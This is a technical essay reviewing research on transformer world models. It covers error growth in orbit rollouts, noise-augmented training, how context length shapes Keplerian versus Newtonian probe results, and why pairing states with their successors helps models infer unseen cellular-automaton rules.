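During training, a model normally receives the true history at every step, a practice called teacher forcing, whereas in a rollout each prediction carries its error into the next step. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error that the model makes in one step from a correct input, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which its update can stretch the gap between two inputs. If $e_n$ is the error after $n$ steps, then

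$$e_{n+1}\le \epsilon+L\,e_n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n\le \epsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

for $L\neq 1$ and a rollout that starts from a correct input. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.01 for $L=0.9$, 0.05 for $L=1$ and 1.16 for $L=1.1$. In the last case the error can exceed the radius of a typical orbit. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) uses this argument to explain failures in learned simulators of physical systems, and adds that in a chaotic system no training method can escape the exponential growth. A lone planet isn't chaotic, so here there is room for a repair.

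Bins offer some protection of their own. If a prediction is wrong by less than the distance to the edge of the correct bin, rounding removes the error, and the next input is the same as it would have been on the true path. A binned model also can't predict that a planet will fly off to infinity, because its tokens cover only a limited range of positions.

But it can still fail within those limits. In *Physics 2*, Liu trained binned transformers on points that move around circles of various sizes at constant speed. Given ten true positions, the more capable models followed the circle correctly for a few steps. Later the predicted point stayed roughly on the circle but jumped between different parts of it. Liu interprets this to mean that the model had learned that the radius stays constant but could not sustain the motion. However, the training sequences had only 50 positions and the rollouts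 ran to 100, so the extra length may have caused part of the failure.

### Training on noisy histories

The second repair prepares the model for its own mistakes. Liu and co-authors added Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) to every past position during training, but left the target exact:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\left\|r_{i+1}-f_\theta(r_i+\sigma\varepsilon_i,\ldots,r_0+\sigma\varepsilon_0)\right\|^2 .$$

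Here $f_\theta$ is the transformer, each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh pair of random numbers, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The model is trained on many slightly wrong versions of each history, all with the same correct continuation. To do well, it has to make similar predictions for similar histories, which lowers the factor $L$. The best noise level was $\sigma=0.1$. Errors still accumulated at much lower levels, and much higher levels obscured the orbit.

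Training with noise predates its use on orbits. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020) used noise in a particle simulator for the same reason: a model trained only on perfect inputs has no training on the imperfect ones it generates. Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to musical audio in *Continuous Autoregressive Models with Noise Augmentation Avoid Error Accumulation*. Liu and co-authors took their version, noisy context learning, from the image generator in *Beyond Next-Token* (2025).

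*Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates* (2026) clearly shows a drawback of noise in its figures for a simulated beam that bends under load.

| Noise in training | Error over the whole rollout | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1903 | 0.00028 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2857 | 0.00033 |
| 0.002 | 0.0398 | 0.00043 |
| 0.02 | 0.1994 | 0.00070 |

The middle level reduced the rollout error almost fivefold, while the one-step error rose by half. Anyone who had chosen the noise level by one-step accuracy would have chosen none. (The smallest amount did worse than no noise at all, which may just be variation between training runs.)

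The one-step error rises because noise biases the rule the model learns. Suppose a quantity never changes, so the correct rule is to copy it. If its values have a variance of 1 and a linear model receives them with noise of $\sigma=0.1$, the best prediction is the noisy value divided by 1.01, because part of the input is noise. Each step shrinks the quantity by only about 1%, but a 50-step rollout shrinks it by 39%. A model that averages over many past values has less of this bias. *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators* (2024) analyses the same trade-off for linear systems and finds that stronger noise stabilises a simulator sooner but distorts it more.

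### Regression against classification

With the noise added, Liu and co-authors compared the classifiers and regression models on orbits. They chose the best number of bins for the classifiers and the best noise level for the regression models, converted each predicted bin to the position of its centre, and measured the average distance from the true path over the 50 generated positions. The regression models had a smaller average error at every data size tested. They also needed less data, since with 100,000 training tokens the classifiers were still clearly overfitting and the regression models were not.

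Without noise, however, regression could do worse than the best classifier when there was a lot of training data. This probably explains why Vafa and colleagues, who had 20 billion tokens, went back to bins after trying continuous coordinates.

The result is weaker evidence for continuous coordinates than it seems, because Liu and co-authors tuned noise only for the regression models. One can also add noise to a position before assigning it to a bin, and a classifier trained with tuned noise might have closed some of the gap. The comparison does show that models can forecast accurately with continuous coordinates, which was all Liu and co-authors needed before turning to forces.

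The noise may also have made the model less likely to learn Newtonian dynamics, since noise affects the local update more than it affects a fitted ellipse. With $\sigma=0.1$, the straight-line part of the local update is off by about 0.22 in each coordinate. By comparison, a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves only about 0.2 between observations, and gravity bends that step by 0.04. When Liu and co-authors examined the repaired model with its full history, it had become Keplerian, and Newton's forces emerged clearly only after they shortened the context.

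## Cutting the context to two positions

The third change in *From Kepler to Newton* is temporal locality. Liu and co-authors had already changed their transformer to predict coordinates directly and train on noisy histories. They then cut the number of past positions it receives from 100 to 2. With 2 positions, a linear probe could recover the force on the planet from the network's activations almost perfectly. With 100, it could recover the shape of the orbit almost perfectly and the force much less well, but the forecasts were better. This is good evidence that the length of the history affects which quantities a transformer represents, but weaker evidence that the short-context network predicts by calculating forces, because Liu and co-authors report no controls for the probe. They also didn't test either network on unfamiliar orbits.

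### What the probes found

Liu and co-authors chose a context of two because planetary motion has a Markov order of two when the model receives only positions, meaning the next position depends only on the previous two. They shortened the context itself, not just the attention window, so stacked layers couldn't pass along information from older positions.

The planets came from the dataset used earlier to compare forecasts. Each orbit has a random orientation, and each record starts at perihelion, the planet's closest point to the star. With eccentricities of up to 0.8, distances in the data range from 0.1 to 3.6, and the star's pull varies by a factor of about 1,300.

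Liu and co-authors probed for Newtonian and Keplerian quantities. The Newtonian ones were the strength of the force and its $x$ and $y$ components. The Keplerian ones were the semi-major axis $a$ (half the ellipse's longest diameter), the semi-minor axis $b$ (half its shortest diameter) and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points from the star toward perihelion, and with $GM=1$ its length equals the eccentricity. The researchers probed the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and the hidden units inside the MLPs, and reported the best score from anywhere in the network.

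| Positions in the context | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the orbit's shape | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

If the probes covered whole orbits from the dataset's distribution, an $R^2$ of 0.9 for the semi-major axis means a typical error of 0.14, and 0.998 means 0.02. For one component of the force, 0.9 means an error of about 0.5 and 0.999 means about 0.05, compared with a total force of 1 at distance 1. So the probes recovered at best a crude estimate of the force from any layer of the long-context network, and they could still recover a rough estimate of the orbit's size from the short-context network.

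Liu and co-authors also tried context lengths between 2 and 100, but they describe the results inconsistently. In the main text they call the change a phase transition, and Liu called it "sharp" in the accompanying blog post. In the appendix they call it monotonic and write that longer contexts make the networks "progressively more Keplerian and less Newtonian". A monotonic change can be abrupt, but "progressively" suggests a gradual one, whereas a phase transition happens at a critical value. The caption under the appendix plot reverses the finding, attributing the Newtonian model to larger contexts. This is almost certainly a slip, since it contradicts both the main text and the paragraph that the plot illustrates.

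### Why the longer history forecasts better

According to Liu and co-authors, the forecasts are better because noise disturbs a fitted ellipse less than a force calculation. The same reasoning applies to a model's own errors. After two predictions in a rollout that starts from 50 true positions, a model with a context of 2 has no true positions left in its input, while a model with a context of 100 still has all 50.

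Straight-line motion shows how much this can cost. Suppose a model applies the rule $x_{t+1}=2x_t-x_{t-1}$ and adds a random error of size $\epsilon$ to each prediction. A wrong position also gives a wrong velocity, so each error doubles after one more step, triples after two, and so on. After 50 steps, the typical total is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{1^2+2^2+\cdots+50^2}\approx 207\,\epsilon,$$

so a one-step error of 0.001 grows to about 0.2. Gravity changes the details, but an error in the planet's energy still gives it the wrong period, and the predicted planet steadily runs ahead of the real one or falls behind. A model that keeps fitting the 50 true positions can resist this drift.

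A separate physics-forecasting test in *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) compared predictors that received compressed versions of the latest 2, 4, 8 or 20 frames. Cutting the context from 20 frames to 4 made the first two forecasts more accurate. Forecasts further ahead lost more accuracy when the network that compressed the frames had been trained with a transformer than when it had been trained with a GRU, a type of recurrent network.

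Christou and colleagues added physical structure to models of planets and pendulums, keeping the planetary model's full history, and found that a better estimate of local acceleration doesn't necessarily make long rollouts more reliable. A scientist might still prefer the network that learned the force, but if the only goal is to predict the planet's position in 50 steps, the two-position limit made the model worse.

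### Two positions still determine the ellipse

The usual reading of the experiment is that a network with only two positions can't fit an ellipse and has to calculate forces instead. But two exact positions are enough to determine the whole orbit. On any ellipse, the planet's energy equals $-1/(2a)$, so its position $r=(x,y)$ and velocity $v=(v_x,v_y)$ at one moment give the semi-major axis:

$$a=\frac{1}{2/|r|-|v|^2}.$$

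The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector then gives the orientation and the eccentricity:

$$A=\left(v_yL-\frac{x}{|r|},\;-v_xL-\frac{y}{|r|}\right),\qquad L=xv_y-yv_x.$$

For a planet at $(0.5,0)$ with velocity $(0,\sqrt3)$, the first formula gives $a=1/(4-3)=1$. The angular momentum $L$ is $0.5\sqrt3$, so $A=(1.5-1,\,0)=(0.5,0)$. The eccentricity is therefore 0.5, perihelion lies in the positive $x$ direction, and $b=a\sqrt{1-e^2}=0.87$. The formulas give all four Keplerian quantities that Liu and co-authors probed.

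The network receives a second position instead of a velocity. Dividing the displacement by $\Delta t$ gives only the average velocity over the interval, but the exact velocity can be found by solving Lambert's problem, which is to find the orbit that connects two positions in a given time. The problem has one solution if the planet makes less than a full revolution and the direction of travel is known. Both conditions hold here, because even the fastest planet needs 11 steps to go around once, and Liu and co-authors made every orbit by rotating a standard one, which doesn't reverse its direction.

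A model that sees only two positions can still find the Keplerian ellipse, but the computation is harder. With three or more positions, a model can find the ellipse by solving linear equations. With two, it has to solve Lambert's problem, which has no such simple formula and which astronomers solve by successive approximation. Computing the force takes only the current position and the formula $-r/|r|^3$. Training probably favours whatever the network can compute easily from its input, which would explain the results without assuming that two positions rule out a fitted ellipse.

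The dataset may also have given the long-context network an unintended shortcut. Every record starts at perihelion, so the first position points exactly along the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. For orbits drawn as in the dataset, a linear regression on the first position's raw coordinates predicts the components of that vector with an $R^2$ of about 0.35. If the network scales the first position to length one, it has the exact orientation, and only the eccentricity is left to determine. A network with a context of 100 can use the first position throughout the record, while a network with a context of 2 loses it after the second observation. Some of the Keplerian advantage could come from this shortcut instead of from fitting a curve to the whole history. Starting each record at a random point on the orbit would test this.

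### The force rule is approximate at this time step

The local update from the opening section, $2r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)+\Delta t^2a(r(t))$, uses the acceleration at the current position for the whole interval. With $\Delta t=0.2$, that is often a poor approximation. In the earlier example, the planet at $(0.5,0)$ has an acceleration of 4 toward the star, so the method, starting from the exact position and velocity, gives $x=0.5-\tfrac12(0.04)(4)=0.420$ after one step. The true value, from Kepler's equation, is 0.425. If the update starts from two exact positions, as a transformer with a context of 2 would have to, it gives a slightly worse value of 0.415.

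The errors are far larger on the most extreme orbits. With $a=0.5$ and $e=0.8$, the planet passes within 0.1 of the star, where its acceleration is 100. One step from perihelion, starting from the exact velocity, puts it at $(-1.90,\ 0.85)$. Its true position is $(-0.29,\ 0.29)$, because during that interval it swings through about 135 degrees and the pull changes direction and weakens.

An accurate short-context network therefore can't just calculate the force at the current position and take one step. It would have to correct the result, split the interval into smaller steps, or use the ellipse. The first correction can be found by adding the Taylor expansions of the previous and next positions:

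$$r(t+\Delta t)+r(t-\Delta t)=2r(t)+\Delta t^2\,\ddot r(t)+\frac{\Delta t^4}{12}\,\ddddot r(t)+\cdots$$

The last term shown depends on velocity as well as position, so even a perfect record of the force would not include it. The high probe score shows that the force is present in the activations, but gives little information about how the network uses it to compute the next position.

### What the force probe can and can't rule out

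Force depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive. A network could therefore score high without calculating the force in order to predict the motion.

One such possibility is that the raw coordinates already give the force away. In this dataset they don't. For orbits drawn as in the dataset, regressing one component of the force on the matching coordinate gives

$$R^2=\frac{\langle 1/r\rangle^2}{\langle r^2\rangle\,\langle r^{-4}\rangle}\approx\frac{0.92^2}{2.31\times5.51}\approx0.07,$$

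where $r$ now stands for the distance to the star and the angle brackets are averages over time and over all the orbits. For the strength of the force the score is zero, because the orbits point equally in every direction. The wide range of distances makes this a demanding test, and even the long-context network's 0.9 is well above the baseline.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the probe may be computing acceleration from the network's own prediction. If the network's last layers hold the next position as well as the two latest ones, a linear probe can take their second difference and divide by $\Delta t^2$ to approximate the acceleration. This works however the network made the prediction, so a network that used only ellipses could still appear to represent force. For the planet at $(0.5,0)$, this method gives an acceleration of $-3.76$ instead of $-4$. At the perihelion of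 the extreme orbit, it gives about $-19$ instead of $-100$.

These large errors strengthen the case for the short-context network. Orbits with an eccentricity above 0.6 and a semi-major axis below 0.75 make up about 4% of the dataset but contribute about 44% of the variance in the force. The second difference is often very inaccurate on these orbits, so it is very unlikely to produce an $R^2$ of 0.999. The long-context network's $R^2$ of 0.9, however, could come largely from its accurate predictions.

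An untrained network might also score well. Even with random weights, an MLP turns two coordinates into hundreds of curved functions, and a linear probe can combine these to approximate many other functions of position, perhaps including the force. On one of the Othello scores, the untrained transformer matched its trained counterpart. Liu and co-authors report no untrained control. The long-context network partly substitutes for one, since it had the same current position and scored lower, but its attention layers could also mix in up to 99 other positions, which might have made the force harder to read. An untrained network with a context of 2 would be a cleaner comparison and easy to run.

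Even if an untrained network scored badly, someone would still have to show that the trained one uses the force. A researcher could change the encoded force in the activations and check whether the predicted path bends by the matching amount, much as Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi on its internal map. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) had already done some of the groundwork in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, which investigated how transformers model a simple harmonic oscillator (an idealised spring). They wrote that their analysis could extend to nonlinear systems, such as gravity.

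Liu and co-authors don't report running Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe on their networks or fine-tuning them to output forces, so they haven't directly shown that the short context repairs the failure that prompted their work. The short context probably would repair it for fine-tuning on familiar orbits, because a linear probe can already read the force from the network at 0.999, and the network would need only one more linear layer to output it. It is harder to guess whether the network would also use the Newtonian state to extrapolate from a few labelled examples.

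Liu and co-authors acknowledge that a linear probe finds only what researchers already know to look for, and that the network does not output an equation. They suggest that a fully autonomous "AI Physicist" would need another component, such as symbolic regression, to search the activations for laws. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the context-length experiment.

### How noisy were the two positions?

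The best noise level in the forecasting comparison was $\sigma=0.1$, but Liu and co-authors don't state which level they used when they shortened the context. It could make a large difference. The velocity between two positions with independent errors is wrong in each component by about

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\Delta t}=\frac{1.414\times0.1}{0.2}\approx0.7,$$

while a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves at a speed of 1. A network that trained on such data could hardly tell how fast the planet was moving. Its best prediction would rely heavily on how planets at that distance usually move, since all the planets circle in the same direction. Such a network would be local in time but would mostly have learned averages from its training data.

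If the probe's target was the true force, its results can't have come from positions with an error of 0.1 in each coordinate. At distance 1, an error that size changes each component of the force by about 0.16, three times the typical error that an $R^2$ of 0.999 allows. The changes are far larger closer to the star, where most of the variance comes from. Either the probe used much cleaner positions, or its target was the force at the noisy positions. The score is therefore weak evidence of how much noise there was in training.

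The choice also affects how to interpret the comparison. If Liu and co-authors trained at $\sigma=0.1$ for every context length, the short-context network had a much harder task, so its worse forecasts are unsurprising. With little or no noise, two positions would determine the orbit almost exactly, so the gap in forecasts would have to come mainly from the networks' own errors.

### Unfamiliar orbits

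A Newtonian network would be useful in practice because it should work where a Keplerian one fails. Liu and co-authors expect a model that fits curves to predict only familiar trajectories, and a model that has learned the rule to predict equally well in situations strictly outside the training data. They call this speculation, and none of their experiments tests it.

A comet would make a good test. Suppose an object passes $(1,0)$ at a speed of 1.5, which is above the escape speed of $\sqrt2$. The force there is the same as on any planet at that distance, so one local step gives a good prediction, about $(0.98,\ 0.30)$. The formula for the semi-major axis gives $a=1/(2-2.25)=-4$, and no ellipse has a negative size. A network that had learned only to continue ellipses would have to extrapolate, while a network with the correct force rule could carry on as before. (A human astronomer would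 simply switch to a hyperbola, which obeys the same general equation as the ellipse.)

The short context helps only with changes that leave the learned force law intact, so changing the star's mass could reverse the advantage. Planets follow ellipses and sweep equal areas in equal times around a star of any mass, but a network that learned the force at $GM=1$ would miscalculate the force around a star with a different mass.

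A short context doesn't guarantee the right force at unfamiliar distances either. Liu's test of straight-line motion with a single attention layer shows how a local rule can fail there. For two positions $x_0$ and $x_1$, the correct prediction is $2x_1-x_0$. Liu found that the layer gave the latest position an attention weight of roughly $0.300+0.068\,x_1-0.006\,x_0$. When he expanded the output and dropped the products of positions, the result was proportional to $0.171\,x_1-0.088\,x_0$, very close to the correct ratio.

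The dropped terms are negligible only when the positions are small. An attention weight also can't exceed 1, but this formula would pass 1 at around $x_1=10$. Although the layer could use only the two latest positions and predicted the next one reasonably well in training, its rule would fail for an object far enough away. Full transformers don't have to rely on this trick, but no data constrains their output beyond the training distances either.

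Liu and co-authors could have tested their speculation by training on a narrower range of distances, then measuring the force and the forecasts outside that range. If the short-context network stayed accurate where the long-context one failed, that would be much stronger evidence for the practical value of the local rule than any probe score on orbits like those in training.

### More than one world model

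In his blog post, Liu is less critical of the Keplerian network than the paper is. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without knowing Newton's equations, probably by extending a familiar curve, and he sees no reason to deny that they have a model of the world. He concludes that "world models are not unique". When the data cover only one kind of task, several models can predict equally well, and only data from more varied conditions can distinguish them. For example, Newton's formula for kinetic energy works very well until objects move at close to the speed of light. Liu says that people in a parallel universe with the same physical laws might have developed a fundamentally different theory.

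For a lone planet, each model's four numbers can be calculated from the other's. Because the conversion is nonlinear, a linear probe can show which set is easier to read from the network. The two sets are different ways for the network to represent the orbit, but both models predict the same motion for undisturbed planets around one star.

Liu and co-authors are harsher in the paper, where they write that a Keplerian model succeeds by fitting complex curves to past data, "effectively memorizing the training distribution", and that scientific understanding requires the mechanism that generates the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* offers a reason to reject that description. Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands some property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorizing it, has a stable connection to the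 target, and can derive predictions from the model. He treats understanding as a matter of degree and uses planetary orbits as an example. Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used, could predict positions by interpolating between them and understood a little. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood still more because he could derive the ellipse from a force. Gauss went further by relating the inverse-square law to a field that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space.

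In this account, a system memorizes when its description of the data grows with the amount of data, as a lookup table does. A hundred positions on an orbit contain 200 numbers. Kepler's laws and four numbers, which specify an ellipse and a place on it, can replace them. The same four numbers would also cover another hundred positions from that orbit. If the long-context network really works this way, it has compressed the record rather than memorized it.

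Newton's law also needs four numbers for each planet, the position and velocity at the start. On this dataset it is therefore not obviously a shorter description than Kepler's laws, and searching only for the shortest description would do little to favor it. It becomes the shorter description when the same law must also cover comets, moons, tides and several planets that pull on one another. Freeborn argues that current deep learning systems often have real but fractured understanding, made of locally reliable pieces that no small set of general principles unites. A Keplerian transformer would be one such piece, and so would a network that calculates forces correctly only around the one star in its training data.

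This makes the choice of data as important as the choice of architecture. *From Kepler to Newton* claims in its conference abstract that without the right inductive biases it is "impossible to learn" the correct law. The experiment can't support that, because it used only one kind of system, and a model might also learn the law from the more varied training that Liu himself proposes. The abstract also says that the biases needn't contain much knowledge of the law. But Liu and co-authors chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation is of second order. A scientist with data from an unknown system would first have to find out how many positions to use, perhaps by comparing several context lengths. In this experiment, the forecast errors would have led them to choose a long context.

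Liu doesn't recommend cutting the context as a general design either. He considers hard limits undesirable for tasks that need long-term consistency, such as generating video, where a model may have to remember something it saw long before. He argues that forces act locally in time but meaning often depends on the whole sequence, so he would rather have at least some attention heads work locally while the model as a whole keeps its history.

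## Cellular automata: storing each state with what followed it

In the orbit experiments, the force law was the same in every training example, so a transformer could store it in its weights and apply it to two positions. When the law changes from one example to the next, a model can only infer it from the earlier observations. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) studied this case. (Ziming Liu was also first author of the orbit study.) They kept the whole history available and changed how the model used it for prediction, mainly by storing each observed state together with the state that followed it.

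Models with this change inferred unseen rules almost perfectly, while the standard models that Guo and Liu trained did not. This is strong evidence that the pairing helps, but their suggestion that conventional models can't learn such rules is weaker, because another group trained fairly ordinary transformers to do a similar task with more data.

### The test worlds

Each world is an 8×8 grid of black and white cells. Opposite edges of the grid join, so every cell has eight neighbours. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour $s$ (0 for white, 1 for black) and its number $n$ of black neighbours. Guo and Liu call the pair $(s,n)$ the cell's situation. Two colours and nine possible counts make 18 situations, so a rule is an 18-row table that gives the next colour for each situation. There are $2^{18}=262{,}144$ such tables.

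The best-known cellular automaton is Conway's Game of Life. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) gives its full rule, with live cells shown in black. A white cell turns black if exactly three of its neighbours are black, and a black cell stays black if two or three are. Every other cell is white in the next frame. The table therefore has a 1 in rows $(0,3)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$, and a 0 in the other fifteen.

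Guo and Liu split the rules at random into 131,072 for training and 131,072 held out. A model receives eight frames of a world and must generate the next eight. The tests have four levels.

| Level | Rules in the test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Game of Life only | Apply one known rule |
| 2 | Rules from the training half, in new sequences | Work out which rule applies |
| 3 | Held-out rules | Infer a new rule from the eight frames |
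| 4 | Held-out rules, with a needed row missing from the frames | Infer the rule and fill the gap from a regularity that all the rules share |

Up to level 3, the sequences are filtered so that the observed frames always include an example of every situation the model will need. Without this filter, a third of the sequences on unseen rules would depend on a situation that the frames never show, and the model would have to guess. Such gaps arise easily because a cell on a random grid has only a 1 in 512 chance of being black with eight black neighbours, and eight frames show the next colour of $7\times64=448$ cells.

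### Scoring whole rollouts

A rollout counts as correct only if all $8\times64=512$ predicted cells are right. A model that gets 99.9% of cells right, with independent errors, would still make a mistake in about 40% of rollouts, because $0.999^{512}\approx0.60$.

In practice, prediction errors cluster. The standard CNN (a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every cell) predicted 96.3% of cells correctly one step ahead on unseen rules. If its errors were independent, it would almost never have completed a rollout, but it completed 18.9% of them. Some worlds are evidently much easier than others. A predictor that ignored the evidence about the rule still completed 4.1%, so that is the real floor at this level.

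Earlier studies mostly measured accuracy on single steps or single cells. According to the summary in *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), small CNNs rarely learned even the Game of Life in a 2020 study by Springer and Kenyon. LifeGPT, a transformer trained on 10,000 random boards of 32×32 cells, later predicted the next board perfectly in 109 of 110 tests. AutomataGPT, trained on about a million sequences from 100 rules, reached 98.5% one-step accuracy on unseen rules.

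Guo and Liu retrained small versions of both designs on their own task. The LifeGPT version got at least 99.8% of cells right in every run but completed an average of 64.2% of rollouts on unseen rules, and the AutomataGPT version completed about 16%. These versions had roughly a million parameters and new training data, so their scores don't overturn the original results, but they do show that a model can get nearly every cell right and still fail many rollouts.

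### Inferring a rule from eight frames

Suppose a white cell in the last observed frame has three black neighbours, and the rule is unknown. To predict its next colour, a model can:

1. Count the black neighbours, which gives the situation $(0,3)$.
2. Find a cell anywhere in the earlier frames that was in the same situation.
3. Read that cell's colour one frame later and copy it.

If the earlier cell turned black, this one will too, because the rule never changes within a world. After the model has predicted all 64 cells this way, it uses the new frame to predict the next one.

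Language models have a similar mechanism, the induction head. In the sequence A B C A, an induction head finds the earlier A and predicts B, which came after it. The task is harder in a cellular automaton because A is a pattern of nine cells scattered through the sequence, and B is a frame away.

Each world's state consists of the 64 current colours and the 18 rows of the table. If a model already knows the table, the Markov order is one and older frames add nothing, but otherwise it has to extract the rows from the history. Cutting the context to the last frame, as the orbit study cut it to two positions, would have removed all the evidence about the rule. Guo and Liu call their remedy "temporal locality", by which they mean putting each situation next to its outcome, without limiting how far back the model can look.

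### Two-dimensional positions

A transformer reads each frame row by row as a line of 64 tokens. To count a cell's neighbours, it has to find three separate runs of three tokens in the previous frame. Guo and Liu tested this step on the Game of Life, where the rule is fixed and the model has nothing to infer. Their two-layer transformer used rotary positions, a common method that makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are in the sequence. It completed 39.1% of rollouts, and 95% of its errors fell on the 28 cells along the edges of the grid.

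The edges are difficult because the grid wraps around. The left neighbour in the previous frame is 65 tokens back for most cells, but 57 tokens back for a cell in the first column, because that neighbour is at the other end of the row. Guo and Liu then encoded the row and the column separately, which added no parameters, and the transformer completed every rollout.

Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, prove a related limit. They consider a ring of $W$ cells written out frame by frame, with a separator after each frame. At one end of the row, attention has to give more weight to the token 2 places back than to the token $2W-1$ places back. Near the other end it has to do the opposite, so no fixed weighting by distance can work everywhere. The proof covers a single layer whose positional score depends only on distance. Rotary positions are more flexible, so the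 theorem doesn't fully explain the 39.1%.

Two-dimensional positions were less reliable on unseen rules. They raised a four-layer transformer from 82.6% to 99.3%, but a two-layer one dropped from 17.2% to 15.8%. When each token also included its cell's earlier neighbourhood, the gains fell short of the thresholds that Guo and Liu had preregistered (recorded before running the experiment). Two-dimensional positions are also not strictly necessary, since a transformer that learned a separate vector for each place in the sequence, with no built-in geometry, also completed every Game of Life rollout.

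### Pairing a situation with its outcome

The standard CNN can easily find neighbours, and it receives all eight frames. It completed every rollout on the Game of Life but failed on most unseen rules, and five times as much training brought it only to about 21%. Guo and Liu argue that it lacked a link between a situation and its outcome one frame later.

In the modified standard transformer, each token includes the 3×3 neighbourhood of its cell in the previous frame, so it holds both the earlier state around the cell and the colour the cell became. This change added 704 parameters and raised the two-layer transformer's score on unseen rules from 25.8% to 99.9%. The four-layer transformer's score rose from 85.6% to 99.9%.

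Since the attached neighbourhood also shows which cells are adjacent, this experiment can't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of spatial layout. Guo and Liu came closer in another experiment, which varied only the frames stored in each memory item of one attention model and kept the 3×3 neighbourhood available throughout. With single frames, the model completed 87.9% of rollouts with learned positions and 15.6% without them. With two or three adjacent frames, it completed at least 99.8% either way. It made little difference whether the second frame came before or after the first. The versions didn't all have the same number of weights, but that is unlikely to explain an 84-point gap.

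The key-value shift supplies the same link inside attention. Ordinary attention takes the key and the value from the same position. The shifted version takes the key from a cell $c$ in frame $t$, and the value from the same cell one frame later:

$$o=\sum_{t,c}\alpha_{t,c}\,v_{t+1,c},\qquad \alpha_{t,c}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,q^\top k_{t,c})}{\sum_{t',c'}\exp(\beta\,q^\top k_{t',c'})}.$$

Here $q$ encodes the situation of the cell to predict, $k_{t,c}$ encodes an earlier situation, and $v_{t+1,c}$ encodes what happened next. When the query matches a key, attention returns the outcome directly. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) described such a shift for text and proved that it lets a single layer act as an induction head, which normally takes two layers. Guo and Liu use "momentum induction" for any model that stores situations with their continuations, whether through a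 shift, a convolution over two frames or an attached neighbourhood.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours exact matches. Suppose each situation has its own code, so that $q^\top k$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and only one of the 448 earlier cells matches. With $\beta=1$, that cell gets about 0.6% of the attention and the other 447 get the rest. With $\beta=20$, the other 447 together get less than a millionth. Guo and Liu fixed $\beta$ at 20 in a model closely related to the shifted model. Their model also completed every rollout on unseen rules.

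A 142,000-parameter transformer that had to learn both the pairing and $\beta$ settled on $\beta$ values below 1 and completed 88.8%. Its first-step error rate was 7% to 23%, depending on the run, for situations that appeared only once in the history, and zero for those that appeared 17 times or more. But fixing $\beta$ at 20 didn't help in the one run that tested it, so weak matching was probably not the transformer's only problem.

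With the key-value shift, a model of 2,625 parameters completed every rollout on unseen rules in all three runs. The largest standard transformer, with 6.6 million parameters, averaged 52.7%. The small model's result is less surprising given that Guo and Liu built most of the solution into it. Its filters cover exactly the 3×3 neighbourhood and wrap around the edges, and the shift lines up each cell with its own next state. The model only has to learn to tell the situations apart and read out the answer. The 704 parameters that repaired the standard transformer are better evidence for pairing, since the rest of that network stayed the same.

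The shift also doesn't suit every design. Guo and Liu predicted that it could replace the two-frame convolution in one of their diffusion models, but the swap reduced completed rollouts from 97.7% to 49.0%.

### Larger transformers and failed runs

Guo and Liu preregistered three predictions about the standard transformer on unseen rules. They were right that it would never become exact, but wrong that it would complete only about 0 to 5% of rollouts and that it would improve steadily with width.

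| Width and depth | Parameters | Completed rollouts in three runs (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 2 layers | 166,000 | 17.8, 28.6, 31.2 | 25.8 |
| 128, 4 layers | 925,000 | 92.6, 76.4, 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 192, 6 layers | 2.87 million | 49.0, 4.1, 58.9 | 37.3 |
| 256, 8 layers | 6.58 million | 4.1, 84.7, 69.2 | 52.7 |

The runs at 4.1% never learned to use the evidence about the rule. More training sometimes helped. A 192-wide run with the same random seed as the one at 49.0% reached 88.3% after five times as many steps. But one of the 256-wide seeds succeeded in the short run and got stuck in a separate long one. The largest transformer's average therefore combines two fairly good runs with a complete failure, and reflects unreliable training more than what a network of that size can represent. Guo and Liu conclude much the same, writing that "structure buys reliability, not capability".

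Kazemian and colleagues reliably trained two-layer transformers with learned positions on one- and two-dimensional automata, without building in the pairing of each state with what followed it. They tested the models on rules absent from training. The two-dimensional task used a 6×6 grid in which a cell's next state depended on itself and its four direct neighbours. The transformers saw eight frames and predicted the next four, receiving the true history at every step. They predicted every cell of those four frames correctly in at least about 99.9% of sequences.

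That score is equivalent to the strict one Guo and Liu used, because the rules are deterministic and the model always picks its most likely answer. Until a rollout makes a mistake, its input is the true history, so a sequence the model predicts without error from the true history will also be correct as a rollout.

The studies still differ in ways that favour Kazemian and colleagues' transformers. Each of their two-dimensional rollouts had 144 cells instead of 512, the neighbourhood had five cells instead of nine, and the network was much wider, with a width of 1,024. It was also trained for five passes over 50 million sequences, while Guo and Liu's standard transformers were trained on about 20 million sequences in total. Nobody has run both designs on the same task with the same data, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. But part of the answer to the question in Guo and Liu's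 title may be that they didn't train the models for long enough.

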